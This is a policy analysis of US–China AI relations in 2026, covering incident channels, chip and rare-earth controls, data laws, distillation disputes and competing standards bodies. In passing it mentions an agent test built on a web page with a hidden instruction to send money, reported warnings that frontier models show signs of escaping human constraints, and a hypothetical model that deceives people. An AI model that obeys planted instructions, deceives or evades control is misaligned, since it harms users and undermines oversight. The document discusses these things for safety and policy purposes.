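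None of these arrangements is public. In September, Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November there was still no public information about who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Governments may have good reasons to keep a phone number or an encryption method secret, but they have less reason to hide the threshold for an incident, because companies need to know what their government is looking for to report the right incidents promptly.

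A separate line for the armed forces may complicate matters. In September, China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. If an AI-guided drone crossed a border by mistake, officials would need to know which line to use.

### Why each government wants to talk

Each side suggests that the other needed the talks more. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold them because it was "in the lead". Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they pointed to the 28 countries that had joined China in AI partnerships in July. These accounts let each government talk to its rival without looking weak at home.

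American motives are mostly defensive. Bessent wants to prevent misunderstandings and to know more about what China is building. He has also called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An incident channel suits that position because it does not require anyone to slow AI development.

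Washington also wants to limit the scope of the talks. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi. The incident channel is compatible with that position because a telephone line between two capitals imposes no rules on either government.

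Beijing would like the talks to lead to something wider. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in a July speech in Shanghai. Chinese officials also object to American alliances on AI. When a reporter asked on 16 November about a supply-chain agreement that the United States had just signed with nine countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to Zeng's (2026) report for the China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. She added that the two governments were still in touch about the leaders' meeting. China also has a commercial interest in this position, because a country shut out of the best chips gains from any rule that treats AI as common property.

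Fear of the technology itself also appears to be a motive. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

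The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay shows that Chinese officials can now discuss loss of control openly, though it does not commit the government to anything. Because the essay discusses the problems of global governance, it also supports Beijing's case for common rules, and Beijing could have published it for that reason alone. Still, it would be odd to print it if the leadership thought such fears were an American invention to hold China back. A state that worries about losing control of its own models also has a reason to learn how other countries test theirs.

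### A real opening, or only talk?

Wang Zichen, deputy secretary-general of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts, talks between the militaries and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Xiao thinks practical cooperation is possible despite competition and mutual distrust.

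Events since September give them some support. On 16 November, the day Mao Ning criticised exclusive circles, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The leaders still met three days later and, by Bessent's account, reached an agreement on AI. Chinese complaints about similar restrictions had soured a much smaller meeting in Geneva in 2024.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche cited the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example of what such a line can do. But he argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks the two countries might start by exchanging limited, nonsensitive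 technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

Abiri's argument about minimum pledges fits the record so far. The two governments promised to talk and to set up a communication line, and neither promise required them to give anything up. They have not publicly exchanged any methods, test results or warnings under the agreement.

Incident channels are not easy to set up, and their builders do not normally advertise the details, which weakens the sceptics' case. Officials may have been working on definitions and contacts since September without saying so. The governments' record on the schedule, which can be checked, is poor. The Chinese text provided for an exchange in November, but by the middle of the month the governments had announced no separate date for it. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held a public discussion called *What is next for the US-China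 AI safety dialogue?* (2026). By 5 December there appeared to be no public report of a formal session since the New York talks. One may have taken place in private, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend. The leaders still have trade issues to settle, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the truce. Neither government has announced a session of the AI dialogue at the summit.

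A wider G20 agreement on AI is unlikely, because Washington has asked the group not to build new oversight bodies. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that American officials had already cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Any progress on AI would therefore probably come from that meeting. The two leaders could make the incident channel more credible with little effort by naming the office at each end, agreeing on what counts as an incident and setting a date for a test call.

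## Does the contest over chips and data undermine cooperation on safety?

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department extended its chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead. The contest over chips and data has not yet stopped the two governments from talking about AI. It may do more harm by making each side suspicious of the other's safety proposals and giving developers a reason to keep a rival's testers away from their models.

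### Chips that both governments ration

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, from the older Hopper generation. Until January 2026, American officials refused such licences by default. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, replaced that default with a case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

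A licence brings its own reporting duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The recipient has to screen its customers, and the applicant has to list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The US government therefore already collects detailed reports about who uses certain chips, though for security rather than AI safety.

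China also limited the purchases. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported in July that Beijing was about to let its AI companies buy some H200s. Analysts said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. Five days later, an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

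Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By mid-November it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said this raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement. It also reported that Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chips. H200 sales to China now need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

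### The rule on rented computing

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them. The chips might sit in a Malaysian data centre and belong to a Singaporean firm. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated, but a customer who only rents a chip never receives it.

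The November rule covers this case. It runs to 132 pages, and officials issued it without the usual public consultation. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain the licences.

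EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain kinds of access. TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

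12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

So the threshold equals about 760 H200s. A company training a frontier model would need many more, while a small research group would need fewer.

Diplomacy may also have delayed the controls. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. If Trump is right, the wish for good relations held back the contest, whereas people usually worry that the contest will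 harm relations.

### Chinese chips and Chinese minerals

China is trying to replace American chips with its own, mainly from Huawei. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

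The comparison is between two sites, not two countries. The American advantage is about five to one in Tanner and colleagues' figures for the world's largest AI supercomputers.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap with the most advanced models is larger, because American companies have unreleased models, including the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

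Chinese developers may have kept up through efficient methods, rented chips or distillation, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed. If rented chips mattered a lot, the gap should widen in 2027 as the November rule begins to have an effect.

China's own leverage comes from minerals. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026). Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October 2025, China added five more and claimed control over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign goods made with American chip technology.

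Under a trade deal, China then suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions from blacklisted companies to their affiliates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) records. The White House listed both steps in its summary of the deal. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported that both governments had formalised the longer truce before the leaders met.

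### Data that may not cross the border

Both countries also restrict data exports. In China, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data" or the personal information of more than a million people. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids giving data stored in the country to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred or restricted deals that would give China or five other countries bulk access to sensitive data about Americans. It covers, for example, the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000.

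These laws exist to protect privacy and national security, but they could obstruct an investigation that both governments wanted. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network. The company's engineers would want the server logs to find out what had gone wrong, and the logs might contain patients' records. The hospital could remove the records first, but that would take time and might remove clues. The American rule exempts official government business, so a US agency could send Beijing some data that a company or a university could not. This gives a government-to-government channel an advantage over cooperation between laboratories.

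### The distillation dispute

Distilling a rival's model costs much less than discovering the same abilities from the beginning, and the copy may not inherit the original's safeguards.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

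The dispute affects safety cooperation directly because testers, like those trying to copy a model, send it thousands of unusual questions and keep the answers. A developer looking at its traffic might struggle to tell the two apart. Testing can involve far fewer questions, however. The International Network's language exercise used about 6,000 translated prompts, whereas DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its own R1 model into smaller ones in early 2025. An American developer could therefore limit a Chinese institute to a few thousand questions. This would limit copying but not rule it out, since a small set of well-chosen answers can still teach a model something.

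### Would a dispute over chips stop the talks?

Retaliation is the simplest way the contest can damage cooperation. A government that objects to a new export control can cancel a meeting on AI with little harm to itself, or not answer when the other government tries to reach it. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

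The day after the November rule came out, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman described it as coercion that ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", but also asked for consultation.

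China's actions were milder than its language. On 18 November, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more on AI, and that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with him. The two leaders talked for an hour the next day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Xi spoke of managing differences, and Bessent afterwards described an agreement on military AI. On 24 November, eight days after the chip rule, China extended another pause that was about to expire, when it could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that China's ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use,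 would stay suspended until 27 January 2027.

The distillation accusation did not stop the talks either. Bessent and He Lifeng met 12 days after it, and ABC News reported the agreement on an incident channel within three weeks. In June, China had added ten American firms to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in May, but the two governments did not formally set it up until September, so it is hard to know whether the quarrel delayed it.

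But other disputes can also halt talks between rivals. On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held only one round, in Washington in November 2023. The ministry blamed repeated American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The US State Department replied that Beijing was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

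Even then, some contact survived. In September 2024, China notified the United States before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. In November, Biden and Xi made their joint promise on nuclear weapons in Lima. Warnings and short joint statements may be easier to sustain than a formal dialogue. That is encouraging for an incident channel, but less so for regular exchanges of test methods.

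### Safety proposals that look like containment

Even if the talks continue, each government may doubt the other's reasons for proposing a safety measure. A limit on large training runs would reduce some dangers, but it would also preserve the United States' lead. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but Lim and Kok report that it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told them that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

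Americans give Beijing grounds for this suspicion when they make both arguments at once. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown to improve safety and also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". One can sincerely hold both views, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask who was supposed to slow down. Washington has a similar suspicion, since Trump believes international rules would hold America back.

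This problem is harder to observe than a cancelled meeting, because a government can turn down a proposal without giving its real reason. It should be worst for limits on computing power and mildest for measures that don't change who is ahead. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made this point to Lim and Kok about the alert system, arguing that it rests on shared vulnerabilities, so the two sides don't need to trust each other's strategic aims first.

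### Do China's testers have enough chips?

Controls might also leave Chinese institutes unable to test large models properly. The institutes could then contribute little to a joint exercise and would have to take American results on trust.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary testing needs few chips. In the International Network's cybersecurity exercise, agents had ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The most that one agent could have used was therefore:

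119 × 10 × 2,500,000 ≈ 3 billion tokens

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. The whole test would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model in the Network's pilot. Belfield's estimate for training GPT-4 is roughly 8,000 times as much. A hundred H200s running at 30 per cent of their top speed could finish the test in about a day. Together they have a TPP of about 1.6 million, so a Chinese institute could still rent that many abroad if the reported threshold applies to what each customer rents.

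Some safety work needs more computing power, such as retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities, or building many versions with deliberate flaws to see whether a test catches them. A company short of chips will probably use them to improve its products first, and the "training bottleneck" that analysts described in July suggests that Chinese companies are short of chips. But Britain's institute tests leading American models without owning a data centre like Colossus 2, because the developers give it access. A Chinese institute that wants to test American models will probably find it harder to get permission than to get chips.

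### The case that controls help

Some people argue that chip controls make safety easier to achieve, because slowing China down lengthens the American lead and gives developers there time to be careful. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and finds in testing that its new model deceives people. It could spend two months fixing the problem and still release the model first. With a lead of only two weeks, it would be under pressure to release the model without fixing it.

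An American developer's closest competitors are other American developers, so restricting chip sales to China gives OpenAI no extra time against Anthropic. Nothing obliges a company to use its lead over China for safety, either, and how much of it a rational competitor would use that way is a question for formal models of races. The lead is also small. After several years of controls, it is about three months in publicly available models, which is enough time for one careful round of testing but not for a long pause.

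Governments could also bargain with export controls. Belfield's plan depends on this, since a country would have to accept common safeguards before it could import advanced chips. The exchange of pauses in November 2025 shows that the two governments will trade one control for another, but both were seeking relief from trade restrictions. Neither has publicly offered chips in return for test results or inspections, and the American negotiators said in September that chip controls were not part of the talks.

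The H200 is also a weak offer, because Beijing has been limiting purchases of it. Chinese companies would presumably want newer chips or freer access to rented ones, but Bessent says Trump has taken a "very firm line" on newer chips, and the November rule restricts renting. The offer would also lose value as Huawei's chips improve. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This suggests that the time for such a bargain is limited, though it does not mean that China can do without Nvidia, because running a finished model is easier than training one.

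### Why two cases cannot settle it

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite a dispute over chips, whereas a dispute over Taiwan led to the July 2024 suspension. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Shenzhen was a meeting between leaders at a summit that China was hosting, and it would have been embarrassing to cancel. The talks suspended in 2024 were a new dialogue between officials. China also had a trade truce to protect in 2026.

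China may be more likely to suspend talks over Taiwan than over chip controls. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China cancelled several military talks and suspended talks on climate change for about three months. If Beijing suspends talks only over Taiwan, chip controls threaten AI talks less than they appear to, and an arms sale to Taipei threatens them more.

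Two cases are weak evidence of how often talks survive a serious dispute. If the chance of survival were 50 per cent, one survival and one suspension would be the result half the time. If it were 80 per cent, the same result would still come up about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Twenty cases would be much more informative. Talks would be about 47 times as likely to survive exactly 16 of them if the chance were 80 per cent as they would be if it were 50 per cent. These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which disputes between the same two governments never quite are.

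Governments also choose when to provoke each other. If Lutnick did hold back to avoid a quarrel, officials may have postponed the controls that would have done the most damage. A list of disputes that talks survived would then make the talks look sturdier than they are. Shenzhen is also imperfect evidence because it shows only that a meeting of leaders survived. The working session of the AI dialogue planned for November had not publicly taken place by 5 December, and outsiders cannot tell whether the chip rule had anything to do with it.

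A better record would cover several years and note, after each new export control, accusation or arms sale, whether the next scheduled contact on AI took place on time, late or not at all, and whether officials exchanged anything at it. It would note the same for quiet months, because dialogues also lapse without a dispute, as the one begun in Geneva seems to have done. If meetings were delayed or cancelled no more often after chip controls than in quiet months, the fear of retaliation would look exaggerated. Disputes could still do damage that a count of meetings would not show, if officials kept meeting but exchanged less detailed documents.

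The next few deadlines are already set. China's pause on its newer rare-earth controls and the tariff truce both end on 10 January 2027. The pause on China's gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends on 27 January, and the grace period for the new American chip licences ends in mid-February.

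## Can evaluation methods be shared while technical standards are contested?

Technical standards take years to write, and a country that loses an argument over one may have to live with the result for decades, whereas a government can stop a shipment of chips or minerals within days. Standards also complicate any hybrid arrangement, because a test that researchers share freely today can become a standard that keeps a foreign product off the market.

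### From a test to a condition of sale

One test in the International Network's exercise on AI agents, a web page with a hidden instruction to send money, shows how this could happen. The test is still research practice, so other institutes may copy, change or ignore it. Its writers gain a little influence because their tasks and software are the easiest for others to reuse.

Singapore's national standards body could propose it as an international standard to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Two-thirds of the members voting would have to accept the proposal, and at least five members would have to supply experts. Those experts would settle what the researchers had left open, such as how many attempts each agent gets, which languages to include and whether software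 may mark the answers. Large companies gain most at this stage because they can pay engineers to attend meetings for two or three years.

National bodies then comment on a committee draft and later vote on a finished text, and each country has one vote. The text passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Small countries have the most influence at this stage, and a large country needs allies.

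Once ISO and IEC publish a standard, certification firms can sell audits against it, but these are voluntary unless a government cites the standard in law or a customer cites it in a contract. If a German bank asked for the standard in a tender, a supplier that had already run the test could bid at once, while a competitor might need months to prepare. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a vote in SC 42 can influence the law of a country that sent no experts.

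China took a test of its own along a similar path in under two years. In early 2024, TC260, its national cybersecurity standards committee, issued a specification for the test questions that chatbot developers must keep. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The standard is officially "recommended", but developers can hardly decline to follow it, because regulators use these requirements to decide whether a service may launch.

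Governments have tried to use standards against foreign competitors before. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard. Only a small group of Chinese companies had access to the encryption method, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. Beijing shelved the requirement in 2004 under American pressure, and in 2006 the national bodies in ISO and IEC rejected WAPI in favour of a design from an engineers' association based in the United States.

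### Who votes where

| Body | Who decides | Who runs it | How its texts gain force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat | Contracts, national adoption and trade rules |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national bodies | Danish Standards provides the secretariat | The European Commission cites them under the AI Act |
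| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | More than 190 governments, with companies in the technical groups | A Secretary-General whom the governments elect | National adoption, especially in developing countries |
| NIST | Its own staff, after public comment | The US Commerce Department | Contracts and industry habit, unless a law cites them |
| TC260 | Chinese agencies, institutes and companies | It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration | Regulators apply them before a launch |

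The Chinese complaint that small cliques write the rules fits some of these bodies better than others. In SC 42, China has the same vote as the United States, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018. The United States runs the secretariat, which manages the timetable and paperwork, but this gives it no extra votes.

JTC 21, by contrast, has no Chinese or American members. Since 2023, EU law has also allowed only national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. China isn't in the International Network either. So Beijing has a fair complaint about its absence from the places where new test methods originate, but a weaker one about formal international standards. Poorer countries could complain about both, since a vote in SC 42 is of limited use to a country that can't afford to send engineers.

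Beijing has often favoured the ITU, a UN agency whose members are governments. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, led it from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission keeps a list for Congress of Chinese officials in international bodies. *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2026) covers bodies from the UN Secretariat to the IEC.

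### ISO/IEC 42001 and the late European standards

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI by assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting mistakes. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it does these things, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have both obtained certificates. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024.

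Rivals could agree on ISO/IEC 42001 fairly easily because it doesn't require models to pass any tests. A company can be certified for its procedures even if its model could help someone make a weapon.

The standard did not satisfy the European Union because it lets an organisation judge risks largely against its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In May 2023, the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, the parent organisations of JTC 21, for standards to support the Act, on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act. A company may prove compliance another way, but it must then persuade regulators that its method is good enough.

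JTC 21 missed its first deadline, in April 2025. The first of its drafts, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October. The same month, CEN and CENELEC allowed late drafts to skip a final vote, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission must still assess each finished standard before it can appear in the Official Journal. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

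These standards cover AI in uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on the EU's code of practice to show compliance until a European standard exists. The code therefore already serves much of the purpose of a standard, and the people who design tests under it will have an advantage when a committee starts writing the formal one.

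### American exports and European law

The United States tries to establish its methods before a committee votes on them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. A foreign ministry that runs an American model on American chips will probably test it with American tools, so American methods can become common practice without a formal vote.

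The U.S. government also works on the methods directly. In 2025, NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as AI testing that private standards bodies can develop. The Commerce Secretary has told CAISI to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST also promises that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the International Network as well as for sound measurement science, so the government evidently doesn't regard measurement as neutral.

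NIST's guidance is voluntary, but that can change without any action by NIST. Texas, for example, gives companies a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

The EU relies on the size of its market to spread its standards. A foreign company that wants to sell high-risk AI to its 450 million people must comply with the AI Act, and may find it cheaper to use the same procedures everywhere. This strategy depends on finishing the standards, and delay gives companies more time to adopt methods developed elsewhere.

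China is trying to shape AI standards and rules both at home and internationally. A 2024 government guide, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. It also called for Chinese organisations to help write more than 20 international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat Beijing's diplomacy on AI rules as a direct challenge to American companies. The most ambitious part of that diplomacy is a new international organisation.

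### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Others, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, have since followed, bringing the number of founding members to 38.

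Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first founding member to ratify and that preparations for full operations were continuing. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, so it then needed two more.

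Magliveras (2026), who teaches international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and one of its functions is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending.

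If all 38 founding members of WAICO ratified, a valid meeting would need 26 of them. At a meeting of that size, 18 votes, less than half the membership, would carry a decision even if everyone present voted. Magliveras worries more about the early months, when three countries could make up the whole organisation and two could hold a valid meeting. He also thinks that WAICO could issue binding principles without a further treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them.

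It is uncertain whether the World AI Cooperation Organization will write standards. When China proposed it, the Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026, Beijing was prioritising practical cooperation and building AI capacity in developing countries. That may be what members want most, and it could spread Chinese methods even if the organisation writes no standards. Engineers who learn to test AI with Chinese software will probably keep using it, just as buyers of American systems will tend to use American tools.

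WAICO is open to every state, which helps Beijing answer the charge that it has built its own clique. The 29 first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). That is more African support than participants in the policy dialogue had suggested. But no G7 member signed. UN Secretary-General Guterres gave the project some support in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

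The United States responded in August with a draft letter warning 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or a related American statement on AI that they could not also join China's framework, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pax Silica*. The United States could apply the same rule to testing as well as supply chains. Kenya, which belongs to the International Network and has signed the WAICO agreement, would then have to leave one of the two, and the Network could lose its only African member. Kenyan engineers are also among the few who could carry test methods between the American and Chinese groups.

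### Dangerous capabilities in three frameworks

The rivals' safety frameworks are probably closest on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Three documents allow a comparison. The American one is the January 2025 draft of NIST's guidelines on managing misuse risk, from the last days of the Biden administration. The European one is the safety and security chapter of the code of practice. The third is the November 2026 report of the World Internet Conference, which is Chinese-led but does not represent any government's position. The report's contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution.

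| | NIST draft | EU code | World Internet Conference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Misuse risk | Systemic risk | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Dangers | Deliberate misuse, especially in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities |
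| Compute threshold | None | The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | None; it defines frontier AI by capability |
| Limit on capability | Developer decides what risk is unacceptable | Developer defines risk tiers and its own criteria for accepting them | Set in advance |
| Time of testing | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Before release and throughout the model's life | Before deployment, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse |
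| If risk is too high | Delay or limit release | Add safeguards, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model | Keep the means for human takeover, reduced functions, rollback or shutdown |
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law | None |

The three documents are most alike in their procedures. Under all three, developers should look for dangerous abilities before release and have a response ready. An institute could run a single test of whether a model can help with biological weapons and send the results to readers of any of the documents.

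The lists of dangers match less well. NIST's draft is about people who misuse a model, so a test of whether a model would copy itself to another computer falls largely outside its scope. The European and Chinese-led texts both cover that danger, and on loss of control they are closer to each other than to the American draft. The EU code also differs from the other two in naming harmful manipulation as one of its main risks.

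Thresholds differ too. Suppose a developer trained a highly capable model with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would count as frontier AI under the World Internet Conference's definition but fall below the EU's automatic threshold, though the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk. NIST and the EU also let developers decide what result is unacceptable, so two companies could measure the same ability in the same way but set different limits.

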